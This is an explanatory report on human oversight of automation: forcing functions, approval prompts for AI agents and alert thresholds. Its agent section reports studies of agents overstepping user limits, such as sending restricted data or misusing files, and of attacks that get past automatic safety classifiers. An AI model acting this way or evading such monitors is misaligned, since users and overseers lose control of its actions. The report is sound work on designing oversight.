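A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick acceptance and makes the person think about the case. Doctors and pilots have long used them, for example as checklists, or as a rule that a doctor must name an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. For an analyst with a radar track, the options might look like this:

| Device | What happens |
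|---|---|
| Own answer first | The analyst enters a classification, and only then sees the software's label |
| Delay | The label appears after a fixed wait |
| Advice on request | The label appears when the analyst presses a button |
| Named reason | The analyst answers a question about the evidence before accepting |
| Second person | A colleague classifies the same track separately |

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested the first three on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested an ingredient, with an explanation, and was right for 75 per cent of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion at once, while others first had to answer unaided, wait 30 seconds or press a button.

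| | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |
| Rated complexity (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

The forcing devices clearly reduced automation bias, yet accuracy over all meals hardly changed, apparently because people who had to think first resisted more bad advice but also passed up some good advice. A quarter of the suggestions were wrong, so accuracy on the other three-quarters must have been about 67 per cent with a forcing device ((57 − 0.25 × 27) ÷ 0.75) and about 72 per cent without one. Forcing devices are worth using where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one. On meals where the AI was wrong, people with a forcing device were still right far less often than people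 who had no AI.

The three devices did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment gives no reason to impose a 30-second wait, which would take up half of the minute an analyst has. Recording an answer first at least lets the organisation measure RAIR and RSR.

Participants found the forcing devices more complex, and rated them slightly lower for trust and liking, though not significantly so. Of all the designs, those people liked and trusted least gave the best results when the AI was wrong. A team that chooses between prototypes by a satisfaction survey could therefore drop the one that helps people catch the most errors. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy mental effort. When the AI was wrong, they got the whole answer right (the ingredient and its best replacement) 11 per cent of the time with a forcing device and 2 per cent without. For people who enjoy mental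 effort less, the figures were 6 and 3 per cent, which was not a significant difference.

Later tests have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing devices failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), specialists marked brief awakenings in sleep recordings. Accuracy improved most when they used the AI afterwards as a quality check, but many wanted its help from the start because it made the work quicker. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants record a conclusion, the evidence for it and their confidence before they see the software's conclusion, but leaves open whether this would make them stick to a wrong first answer.

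The effect of asking operators for a reason depends heavily on the question. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained an error, such as a missing step. One group answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan's steps. Another picked the most critical step and considered what would follow if it changed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

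People who answered questions about assumptions accepted fewer faulty plans than the what-if group, but not significantly fewer than people who answered no questions. In a model that adjusted for the task and for participants' traits, the assumptions group had lower odds of judging a plan correctly than people who answered no questions (odds ratio 0.45). These results support a much weaker claim than the researchers' conclusion that the questions about assumptions did most to reduce over-reliance. In separate interviews, people found the what-if questions more helpful, although the what-if group had accepted the most faulty plans.

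An analyst can easily get past a free-text box for reasons by typing "agreed". A question with a definite answer that changes from track to track, such as "How far is the nearest airport?", at least makes the analyst look at the reading. The vehicle experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, in which people answered questions about the software's information after every mission, gives this some indirect support.

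### Bringing in a second person

In hospitals, one nurse prepares a dose of a dangerous drug and another checks it independently. *Barriers and Facilitators for Medication Safety in Emergency Care*, a study based on interviews with 26 emergency staff, found that a distraction-free zone would make this check easier, but interviews cannot show how many errors the second nurse catches.

A second person's check catches far fewer errors if that person defers to the first. If two people each catch 80 per cent of errors and work independently, 4 per cent of errors get past both. If the second person accepts the first one's signature without checking in half of cases, 12 per cent get past both.

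Having two people check everything also doubles the work. It takes less work to have one person and the AI answer separately, and a second person decide only the cases where they disagree. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares a scheme of this kind with giving people AI advice, and reports that combining independent judgements improves accuracy. For Analyst A in the first section, this scheme would send 30 disputed tracks in every 100 to a colleague. A got 16 of those right after seeing the AI's advice, so the colleague would have to get at least 17 right to improve on A, and at least 21 to improve on the AI. Nobody would recheck the 70 tracks where A and the AI agreed, though some of those labels may also be wrong.

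### Confirmation steps and alternatives to them

The simplest check is a confirmation box that reads "Are you sure?". It works poorly when errors are rare. Doctors, for example, enter more than 99.9 per cent of orders for the right patient, so the box would interrupt about a thousand correct orders for each wrong one.

Some hospitals have instead put the missing information where doctors will see it anyway. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* covers 2,558,746 orders for 71,851 patients. Doctors made significantly fewer wrong-patient errors when the patient's photograph appeared in the banner of the record, which required no extra clicks. *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events* (Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues, 2024) examines a children's hospital system. With a photograph in the record, the odds that someone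 would withdraw an order and re-enter it, a common sign of a wrong-patient error, were 40 per cent lower. Neither study assigned photographs at random, so other differences between the patients may explain part of the effect.

A stricter rule, limiting doctors to one open record at a time, did worse. A safety guide for hospital record systems used to recommend this limit, but *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* removes the recommendation because a randomised trial and several other studies found that it did not reduce errors. Staff also found risky ways round the limit, such as using a colleague's login.

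A command post has a similar problem if analysts sometimes classify the wrong track. A small map beside the "enter" button, highlighting the selected track, would let them notice the mistake without interrupting them when they have selected the right one.

### Approving what an AI agent does

An AI agent is software, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task through a series of actions such as editing files, running commands and sending messages. Many agents show an approval prompt, which lets a person allow or refuse an action before the agent takes it. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer they could barely inspect or control.

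Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of approval prompts. Claude Code is the company's programming agent. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task in a test environment. In each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Testers refused it 143 times (13.6 per cent). The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, a decline known as approval fatigue. An automatic classifier that checks each action blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent), regardless of session length.

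The testers added almost nothing to the automatic check. They refused only six commands that it let through, and they approved 800 that it blocked. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent, and missed the other 110.

Anthropic sells the product and was explaining why it had made the automatic check the default. It does not report how many harmless commands the check blocked in the test, and the testers were not working on their own code. But the difference was 75 percentage points, so the true effect could be much smaller and still be large.

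In real use, Claude Code's users refuse 3 per cent of requests to approve a single action. Most commands are harmless, so this low rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Their settings are more informative. Sixty-two per cent of users have either bypassed permissions or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permissions bypassed. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of 107 software practitioners, 47.7 per cent said they read permission requests carefully, 20.6 per cent said they approved by default, and 33.6 per cent said they had become less careful over time.

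Users refuse 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents. They see each plan before the work begins and can compare it with what they wanted. But they may send a plan back only to improve it, so the figure does not mean that they would catch 39 per cent of dangerous plans.

Reading approval prompts carefully does not always help either. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files. They describe a routine prompt for permission to build a software project that contains a malicious component, which will read the user's secret keys during the build. The prompt does not show this, so even the most attentive user would approve it.

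### Letting people set the rules in advance

People who tire of approval prompts could instead set rules once, before the agent starts. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who work outside software. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model reviewed the actions first and referred the doubtful ones to the person. People in the third group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

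| | Approve every action | Automatic review with prompts | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Actions beyond the task blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The standing rules did worst because most of them left the decision for later. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules (81 per cent), and then approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions they were asked about. Only 15 such actions went through under an "allow" rule. Every action in the private-information category went beyond the task, so "never" would have blocked them all without blocking anything the task needed. But people could not have known this when they set the rule, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask".

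People with standing rules approved 67 per cent of the actions they were asked about, against 40 per cent in the group that was asked about every action. Yan cannot explain the difference, and the two rates do not come from the same mix of people and actions, since people with standing rules saw only the actions that their own rules sent back to them. People in all three groups reported a high sense of control, including those whose rules had blocked the least.

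The figure for automatic review is only 53.9 per cent because participants approved 46 per cent of the overreaching actions that the model flagged. The model had flagged all seven for every participant. If the software had blocked everything the model flagged, it would have stopped every overreaching action, but also three of the eleven necessary ones.

### Why one group caught 14 per cent and another 60

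Yan's participants, who were asked to approve each action, stopped 59.6 per cent of the bad ones, while Anthropic's professional testers stopped 13.6 per cent. Fatigue can account for only a small part of this gap. Some testers saw more than 50 prompts, compared with 18 for Yan's participants, but the testers stopped only about 17 per cent of bad actions even early in a session.

In Yan's study, whether people blocked an action depended heavily on what it was. Of the 34 people asked to approve each action, 30 let the assistant phone the airport, but only 7 let it announce publicly that they were travelling. Most people have a view on who should know they are away from home, while a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer) gives them much less to react to. The two studies also count different things, because an unrequested call to an airport is hardly dangerous. Excluding that call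 raises the blocking rate in this group to about 68 per cent, which widens the gap between the studies.

Wording probably matters too, because Yan described each action in plain language. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested what an approval prompt should contain. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoices into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, and only the file's history reveals the problem. Eighty volunteers, 20 for each of four versions of the prompt, each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

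| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time | Workload (NASA-TLX) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds | 27 |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds | 32 |
| Details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds | 44 |
| The same facts, with a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds | 43 |

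Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence may have added to it, but the adjusted difference between the last two rows was 7.9 points, with an interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse.

Wording cannot be the whole explanation, because the volunteers in the first row saw only a short description and still stopped 45 per cent of unsafe requests, three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. Two other differences may account for much of the rest. First, bad requests made up half of what the volunteers saw and seven in eighteen of what Yan's participants saw, so both groups soon learned to expect them, while the testers saw only one in a whole session. Second, the testers were also trying to finish a coding job, which the prompts interrupted, while the people in the other two studies only had to judge requests. In the earlier experiments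 on automation, too, people with other tasks to do missed more of the machine's failures.

Nobody in any of the three studies risked real money or data, so the stakes explain less than one might expect. The lack of real stakes may still make all three studies poor guides to real work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found strong automation bias mainly in studies of crowd workers or of people doing unfamiliar tasks, and much weaker evidence of it among experts doing their own jobs. An officer approving a real tasking order may well read more carefully than a paid tester. But in a real command post dangerous requests are rare and the officer has other work, which makes it closer to Anthropic's study in the two respects that seem to matter most.

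### Fewer prompts or a person's decision

These results favour letting software check routine actions. In the test, people let through 86.4 per cent of dangerous commands and Anthropic's check let through 11.0 per cent, so the check stopped more than six times as many. It also didn't interrupt anyone. But agents that don't stop for approval take more actions. If the check lets an organisation's agents take about eight times as many actions (86.4 ÷ 11.0 = 7.9), and the share of dangerous ones stays the same, about as many dangerous commands will get through as before.

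Automatic checks also have weaknesses that an average does not show. Anthropic strengthened its check against synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, a safety company, but the check still missed 7 per cent of them. In Hossain and colleagues' system, a monitor that traced where each file's contents came from caught 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but 51 when it received only part of the record. Yan's classifier, which sorted tools into categories so that users' rules could apply to them, would have let through 14 per cent of the tools that a "never" rule should have stopped. Such errors also tend to repeat. A tired person who misses a dangerous command may catch it the next day, but an attacker who finds wording that gets past a classifier can use it on every agent that relies on that classifier.

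Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue for improving human oversight instead of removing it. They think long use of automation weakens the attention and skill that oversight needs. They want developers to add friction at chosen moments, and employers to rotate overseers, train them to recognise fatigue and maintain their skills. They argue for these measures but do not test them on agents. Their account of fatigue is also a good reason not to ask anyone for a hundred approvals a day.

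An operator's decision is most useful when the operator knows something the software does not, such as what the commander intends or which ally is sensitive about its radar data. It is also necessary when someone must answer for the result, as with the release of a weapon. Neither condition applies to most file edits. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A sensible division of work leaves routine actions to the automatic check and gives the operator a few decisions, with enough time to make them properly.

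If the check finds that an action probably breaks the operator's instructions, asking the operator to approve it anyway loses much of the benefit, as Yan's 46 per cent figure shows. The software could instead block the action until the operator changes the instructions to allow it. That takes more effort than one click, so the team should first find out how often the check would block necessary work.

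### Designing the prompts

A team can start by listing everything the agent is able to do and sorting the list by two questions. Can someone undo the action? How far do its effects reach? For an agent that helps an air operations centre, the result might be:

| | Affects only the team's own workspace | Reaches other people, systems or money |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to undo** | Redraw a map layer: do it and log it | Book a shared briefing room: do it after a short countdown in which anyone can cancel |
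| **Hard or impossible to undo** | Delete old sensor recordings: keep a copy first, then ask once for the whole batch | Send track data to an ally: ask a named person every time, or forbid it |

Zhong and colleagues found that the harm was unrecoverable in 40 per cent of the cases where they could tell whether users had recovered, and that 42 per cent of the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. Better engineering can make some actions reversible. The researchers built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user reviews them together. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as they did without staging, with fewer interruptions. Staging cannot undo the leak of a password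 once someone has received it.

The team should then replace strings of small requests with one request to approve the plan, and have the agent ask again only if it needs to do something outside that plan. Approval does not guarantee that the agent will follow the plan, so the software has to compare each action with it, and people should review the finished changes before they take effect.

The prompt should state the effect in plain words. Here is a poor one:

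> **Allow this action?** `share_file(tracks_0412.csv, liaison_cell)`

It names a file and a recipient, and the operator may know both without knowing what the file contains. A better version would be:

> **Send 14 raw radar tracks to the allied liaison cell?**
> The agent copied them from the restricted feed at 09:40 (view the steps).
> Your instruction was: "Send them summaries only."
> Nobody can recall the file after it goes.
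> *Send* · *Don't send this file* · *Stop and change the plan*

The prompt follows Hossain and colleagues' advice to repeat the user's own limit, name the exact action, state its combined effect and link each claim to evidence. The facts should come from a record of what the agent did, because the agent's own summary may leave out the step that matters. A confident but wrong statement in the prompt could cause automation bias. One sentence may also be too little for a long chain of steps, since people approved 7 of 30 violations involving such chains when shown the statement and the same number when shown the log. The prompt has separate buttons because Salerno and colleagues recommend letting people refuse a single action without rejecting the whole approach.

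Good prompts take time to read, which limits how many an operator can handle. The median time for prompts that state the consequence is 33 seconds. At that rate, an operator with ten minutes an hour to spare can judge about 18. If the agent produces 60 an hour, the operator will have ten seconds for each, and the team should return to the sorting table before blaming operators for skimming.

Once the system is in use, the team can log how long each approval takes and how often people refuse, separately for each kind of action. The refusal rate means little on its own, because 3 per cent may be right for an agent that seldom errs. The warning signs are approvals that take two seconds when the text takes fifteen to read, refusals that become less frequent over a shift, and a refusal rate that is the same for deleting records as for opening them. The team can also plant a known bad request now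 and then to measure directly what people catch, as a later section explains.

The team will also be tempted to treat repeated approvals in the logs as standing permission. Salerno and colleagues warn against this, because someone who has approved the same request forty times may only be tired of being asked. As a safer alternative, Yan suggests that the software detect the pattern and propose a narrow rule, such as allowing messages to one recipient, for the operator to accept or reject.

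## Choosing when the system raises an alert

Unlike an approval prompt, an alert appears when software finds something that may need the operator to act. The design team decides how suspicious a track must look before it triggers an alert, and most teams set this threshold low. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the fail-safe approach, which aims to miss as few critical events as possible and produces mostly false alarms. The approach works only if operators keep responding to the alarms.

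### The trade between misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory describes mathematically how to tell real events from background noise. Suppose the software gives every track a threat score. Harmless tracks score 0 on average and hostile ones score 2, and the scores in each group form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The two curves overlap, so no threshold separates the groups completely.

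| Alert when the score exceeds | Hostile tracks caught | Harmless tracks that set off an alert |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 50% |
| 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 2 | 50% | 2% |

Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, here 2. Bias is where the threshold lies relative to the midpoint between them. Changing the bias moves the system from one row of the table to another, so catching more hostile tracks this way always means more false alarms. Only a more sensitive detector avoids this trade-off. If a new radar raised the average score of hostile tracks to 3, a threshold of 2 would catch 84 per cent of them instead of 50, with no more false alarms.

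Real detectors show the same trade-off. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) tested an alarm that predicts when a driver will disengage a car's automation. At a threshold that gave false alarms in 2.3 per cent of the periods without a disengagement, it caught 33 per cent of disengagements. At a threshold with a 10 per cent false-alarm rate, it caught 57 per cent. The false-alarm rate also depends on the length of the interval counted. At the second threshold, it was 5.3 per cent when the researchers counted shorter intervals.

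Before choosing a threshold, a team should convert the false-positive rate into false alarms per hour, because that is what operators experience. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) did this for a system that uses sound to warn drivers of hidden hazards. A limit of 1 per cent on false positives produced 58 false alarms an hour, and a limit of 5 per cent produced 262. The recordings without hazards lasted only about six minutes, so the figure of 58 is based on about six alarms. Even so, few people would accept a false alarm about once a minute, although a 1 per cent limit seems strict.

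### Why most alerts can be false

The base rate is how common the real event is among everything the system examines. When it is low, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that turn out to be real:

PPV = real alerts ÷ (real alerts + false alerts)

or, from the detector's test results:

PPV = base rate × hit rate ÷ [base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate]

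Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 events are real. Setting A catches 99 per cent of them and gives false alerts on 1 per cent of the rest. Setting B catches 90 per cent and gives false alerts on 0.1 per cent. The dismissal rates in the table are assumptions.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Real events that trigger an alert | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| False alerts | 99.9 | 10.0 |
| PPV | 9% | 47% |
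| Real alerts that operators dismiss (assumed) | 40% | 10% |
| Real events acted on | 5.9 | 8.1 |

Setting A is the better detector, as it catches more real events and has a higher d′ (4.65 against 4.37). Yet people act on two more real events with Setting B. This result depends on the assumed dismissal rates. People would act on more real events with Setting A if they dismissed fewer than about 18 per cent of its real alerts.

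Axelsson called this problem the base-rate fallacy in computer security, where attacks are a tiny share of network events. It remains a main cause of alert fatigue two decades later, according to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026).

### How operators respond to false alarms

People tend to respond more slowly, or not at all, after repeated false alarms, a tendency named after Breznitz's 1984 book *Cry Wolf*. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) reports that when a high share of the public warnings for a hazard are false alarms, the warnings become less effective over time at getting people to act in advance.

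*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) isolated the effect by keeping the detector the same and changing only the base rate. In a simulated chemical plant, an alarm sounded for 80 per cent of faulty containers and 40 per cent of good ones. The PPV ranged from 10 to 90 per cent, depending on how common faults were. In the first experiment, 56 students handled the alarms while doing arithmetic and could not check whether an alarm was real. By the second half, they responded to only about 16 per cent of alarms when the PPV was 10 per cent, and to almost all when it was 70 per cent or more.

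If operators treated Setting A's alerts as these students did, they would act on 1.6 of the ten real events. That figure is probably too low for a command post. The students gained two points for a right response and lost two for a wrong one, so when most alarms were false, they scored best by ignoring every alarm. An analyst who knows that a miss could lead to deaths has more reason to respond.

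When Manzey and colleagues let people compare alarms with other data, people left far fewer alarms unanswered, even when checking took more effort. A heavier workload reversed some of this improvement. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) combined 22 studies in which people handled alerts alongside another task. For every 10-point rise in positive predictive value (PPV), the percentage of alarms that are correct, the share of alarms that people acted on without checking rose by about 7 points. The trends for acting without checking and for checking cross at a PPV of about 70 per cent, although only three studies supplied the figures on checking.

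In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, false alarms reduced reliance as well as compliance. Meyer's account would not predict the drop in reliance, because it holds that compliance depends mainly on the PPV, while reliance depends on the negative predictive value, the share of silent cases in which nothing is wrong. That share is at least 99.99 per cent under both settings, so on this account an analyst using Setting A could doubt every tone and still trust the system when it was silent. One of Dixon and colleagues' explanations for their result is that a false alarm is obvious and annoying while a miss may go unnoticed, so people conclude that the whole system is unreliable.

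False alarms can also slow people's responses to real failures. The students with the false-alarm-prone aid responded to 93 per cent of real failures, but took 1.69 seconds after a true alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds for students with a perfect aid and 0.91 seconds for students with no aid. Those with the unreliable aid probably checked the gauge again before they believed the alarm. A team that logs only whether operators respond would miss this delay.

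### The 70 per cent estimate

People can do better without an aid if it is unreliable enough. Wickens and Dixon (2007) pooled 35 results from 20 studies and, as Schuler recounts, put the threshold at about 70 per cent reliability. Aids above that threshold did more good than harm, but with less reliable ones people diagnosed problems less accurately than they did by hand. Reliability explained 41 per cent of the variation in the results, and other factors, such as the task and the type of error, accounted for the rest.

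The estimate is a poor guide for rare events because it is based on the share of all outputs that are correct, including the times the system correctly stays silent. By that measure Setting A is 99 per cent reliable, although 91 per cent of its alerts are false. A system that never raised an alert would be 99.9 per cent reliable, since 9,990 of the 10,000 events need no alert. Schuler's crossing point is also near 70 per cent, but it refers to PPV, the share of alerts that are correct. A system can be well above 70 per cent on one measure and far below it on the other, as Setting A is.

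Reliability well above 70 per cent doesn't guarantee a benefit either. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, an aid with a d′ of 3 gave people its judgements and an estimate of its certainty. People combined these with their own judgements so poorly that their results were close to those predicted by the least efficient model considered. Pairs of people worked together much more efficiently.

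### Where false alarms did less harm

The best evidence against a general cry-wolf effect comes from working air traffic controllers. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) analysed 495 alerts warning that two aircraft were getting too close. Of these, 45 per cent were false, ranging from 28 to 58 per cent across centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no evidence that they ignored true alerts or responded to them late. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. The paper concluded that the alert algorithms needed no substantial change.

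This result fits the laboratory work better than it first appears. Controllers can check an alert against the radar picture, and Manzey and colleagues found that checking greatly weakens the effect. Also, more than half of the alerts were real, which makes the system similar to Setting B. The study gives little reason to expect the same result in Setting A, where one alert in eleven is real.

Alerts can also go unanswered for innocent reasons. *Human factors analysis of safety alerts in air traffic control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) found that controllers did not respond to most of the alerts studied, but many of these were very brief. A team could have the software wait until a condition has lasted a few seconds before raising an alert, which would remove brief alerts but give operators less warning. Even a few seconds can be too long to wait. In the driving study, the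 median alarm at the stricter threshold came only one second before the driver took over.

Hospital evidence is less favourable. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors, of which 30 reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and four mixed. Nurses sometimes ignored alarms or deliberately disabled them. The results may differ partly because a nurse at the other end of a ward has less information to check an alarm against than a controller facing a radar display.

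Driving experiments have produced conflicting results on how false alarms affect drivers' responses to warnings. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, people ignored warnings once the system produced false alarms, whether its reliability was high or low. The paper also cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally despite different false-alarm rates. In one of these studies, false alarms helped because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a hazard.

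Together, the studies suggest that false alarms, which can lead people to ignore alerts, do the most harm when most alerts are false, the operator cannot easily check them and another task is waiting. A team whose operators can check an alert at a glance has more freedom to set a low threshold.

### Why people miss rare targets

Raising the threshold leaves more events for people to find unaided, and people are bad at finding rare things. One reason is that they have a threshold of their own, which rises as targets become rarer. For the threat scores described above, the threshold that does the least harm is:

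best threshold = d′ ÷ 2 + ln(harmless tracks per hostile track ÷ harm ratio) ÷ d′

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the harm ratio is the harm of a miss divided by the harm of a false alarm. If half the tracks are hostile and a miss is as harmful as a false alarm, the best threshold is 1, which catches 84 per cent of hostile tracks. If only one track in a hundred is hostile and the harms are still equal, the best threshold rises to 3.3 (1 + ln 99 ÷ 2), which catches only 10 per cent of hostile tracks.

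So an analyst who tried to be right as often as possible would miss nine hostile tracks in ten. If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the best threshold returns to 1. Operators who get complaints about every false report and seldom hear about a miss will drift towards the higher threshold. They also learn that most searches find nothing, so they stop looking sooner.

An alert can direct attention to a rare target, but people may then search less carefully elsewhere. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* tested this with software that marked suspicious areas on images. People missed far fewer cancers when the mark covered the cancer, but they relied on the marks too much, and wrong marks led to more false alarms. In separate experiments, people missed 21 per cent of cancers when the software showed its marks as confirmation after their own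 search, and 32 per cent when they used an interactive version. An analyst could likewise scan a quiet sector before the software highlights anything, although urgent alerts need to appear immediately.

### Separating "possible" from "likely"

A graded alarm has more than one threshold, so that a strong signal produces a different alert from a weak one. It resembles the confidence displays described earlier, except that the grade also determines how forcefully the system interrupts. Settings A and B could serve as the two thresholds, with signals above B labelled "likely" and those between A and B labelled "possible".

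| Grade | Real events | False alerts | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 9.0 | 10.0 | 47% |
| Possible | 0.9 | 89.9 | 1% |

The single low threshold had mixed these two groups. On average, about 91 "possible" alerts would include only 0.9 real events, or about one in 100, so this grade does not justify a tone. A change of colour on the map would let the analyst check these alerts when there is time.

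It is less certain whether people use the grades well. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019), in *Do we really need more stages?*, gave 60 students one of four alarms based on the same detector. Two were ordinary alarms, one with a low threshold (43 per cent of alerts were real) and one with a higher threshold (69 per cent). The other two had three stages and four stages respectively, counting silence as a stage. The students had a second task and could not check the alerts.

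The four-stage alarm and the ordinary higher-threshold alarm both helped students tell real events from false ones better than the low-threshold alarm did, but the three-stage alarm did not. Students also missed the fewest events with the higher-threshold alarm, even though the alarm itself missed the most. The signal detection formulas imply that it missed about 26 per cent of events and the low-threshold alarm about 3 per cent. These results are the closest experimental support for preferring Setting B, though real events made up 30 per cent of the cases, far more than in most command posts.

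Graded alarms did better in an earlier experiment by the same group, *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, where people made fewer wrong decisions with four stages than with three or with an ordinary alarm. Colcombe, however, found that graded alerts did not make up for the harm a lower threshold did to people's other task. Schuler describes two further tests. In one, by Sorkin and colleagues, grades helped only when the other task was difficult. In the other, by Fletcher and colleagues, grades did not help people distinguish submarines from other objects on a simulated radar display, but they did change where people looked and how readily they reported a target.

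Alert grades, such as "possible" and "likely", seem most useful when an operator is busy, can't check the alert and would respond differently to each grade. If operators open the same panel for both grades, the distinction serves no purpose. The team can see this in the logs, because operators will respond to both grades at the same rate.

### Setting the threshold

A team can begin by running the detector on recorded data, without showing anyone the alerts, to measure the hit rate and false alerts per hour at several thresholds. *Evidence of Absence* chose each threshold on one set of recordings and tested it on another, which guards against choosing a threshold that happens to suit only the first set. If the base rate in the recordings differs from the base rate in real service, the team must correct for the difference with the PPV formula.

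The next step is to measure how operators respond at two or three of those thresholds, with their normal workload and a realistic share of false alerts. A trial in which half the alerts are real will make Setting A look better than it is. The trial should compare how many real events operators act on in time at each threshold.

Any remaining choice then depends on weighing the time spent checking false alerts against the harm from missed events. Suppose each false alert takes five minutes to check. Setting A produces about 90 more false alerts than B per 10,000 events, which adds 450 minutes of checking. If operators dismissed 10 per cent of real alerts under both settings, they would act on 0.81 more real events under A, so A would be worth using only if missing an event were worse than losing about 555 minutes (450 ÷ 0.81). If they dismiss 40 per cent under A, as in the example, B is better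 however harmful a miss is, because A takes more time and also leaves more real events without a response.

When a miss would be a disaster, lowering the alert threshold may produce more disasters, because operators may dismiss the alerts. A commander will probably still want the lowest threshold available, which would be correct in a system without people. Making alerts easier to check could reduce the dismissals and make the lower threshold worthwhile.

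The flag for unfamiliar cases needs a threshold too, but the team can't measure its hit rate directly because nobody has a collection of every object the classifier has never seen. It can instead leave one known category, such as balloons, out of the training data and count how many of them the flag catches. It can then limit how often the flag appears on ordinary tracks. With 200 tracks a day, one of them truly unfamiliar, a flag that catches 80 per cent of unfamiliar tracks and appears on 2 per cent of ordinary ones would be right about one time in six (0.8 ÷ 4.8). That may be acceptable for a quiet mark beside the label, but not for a tone.

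### Noticing that the base rate has moved

A threshold that suits peacetime can be wrong a week later although nobody has touched the software. The number of alerts and the share that prove real help to show what has changed. For Setting B:

| What has changed | Alerts per 10,000 events | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19 | 47% |
| Real events rise from 10 to 50 | 55 | 82% |
| False-alarm rate rises from 0.1% to 0.46% | 55 | 16% |
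| Real events fall from 10 to 2 | 12 | 15% |

The second and third rows have the same number of alerts but need opposite responses. The second row has more threats, so the best threshold is lower. In the third, something has made harmless tracks look hostile, perhaps jamming or a new type of civilian drone, so the detector needs attention.

The fall in the last row is hard to see at first. The count will usually vary between about 10 and 28 by chance, so 12 alerts would not stand out, but a total of 59 over five such periods would, because the expected total is 95. By then operators may already have started to dismiss more of the alerts, so a rise in dismissals can be an early sign that the PPV has fallen.

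The team has to calculate the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are real, from confirmed outcomes, not from operators' responses. If operators dismiss real alerts without checking them and the log records those alerts as false, the measured PPV will fall, and the team may raise the threshold because of operators' mistakes.

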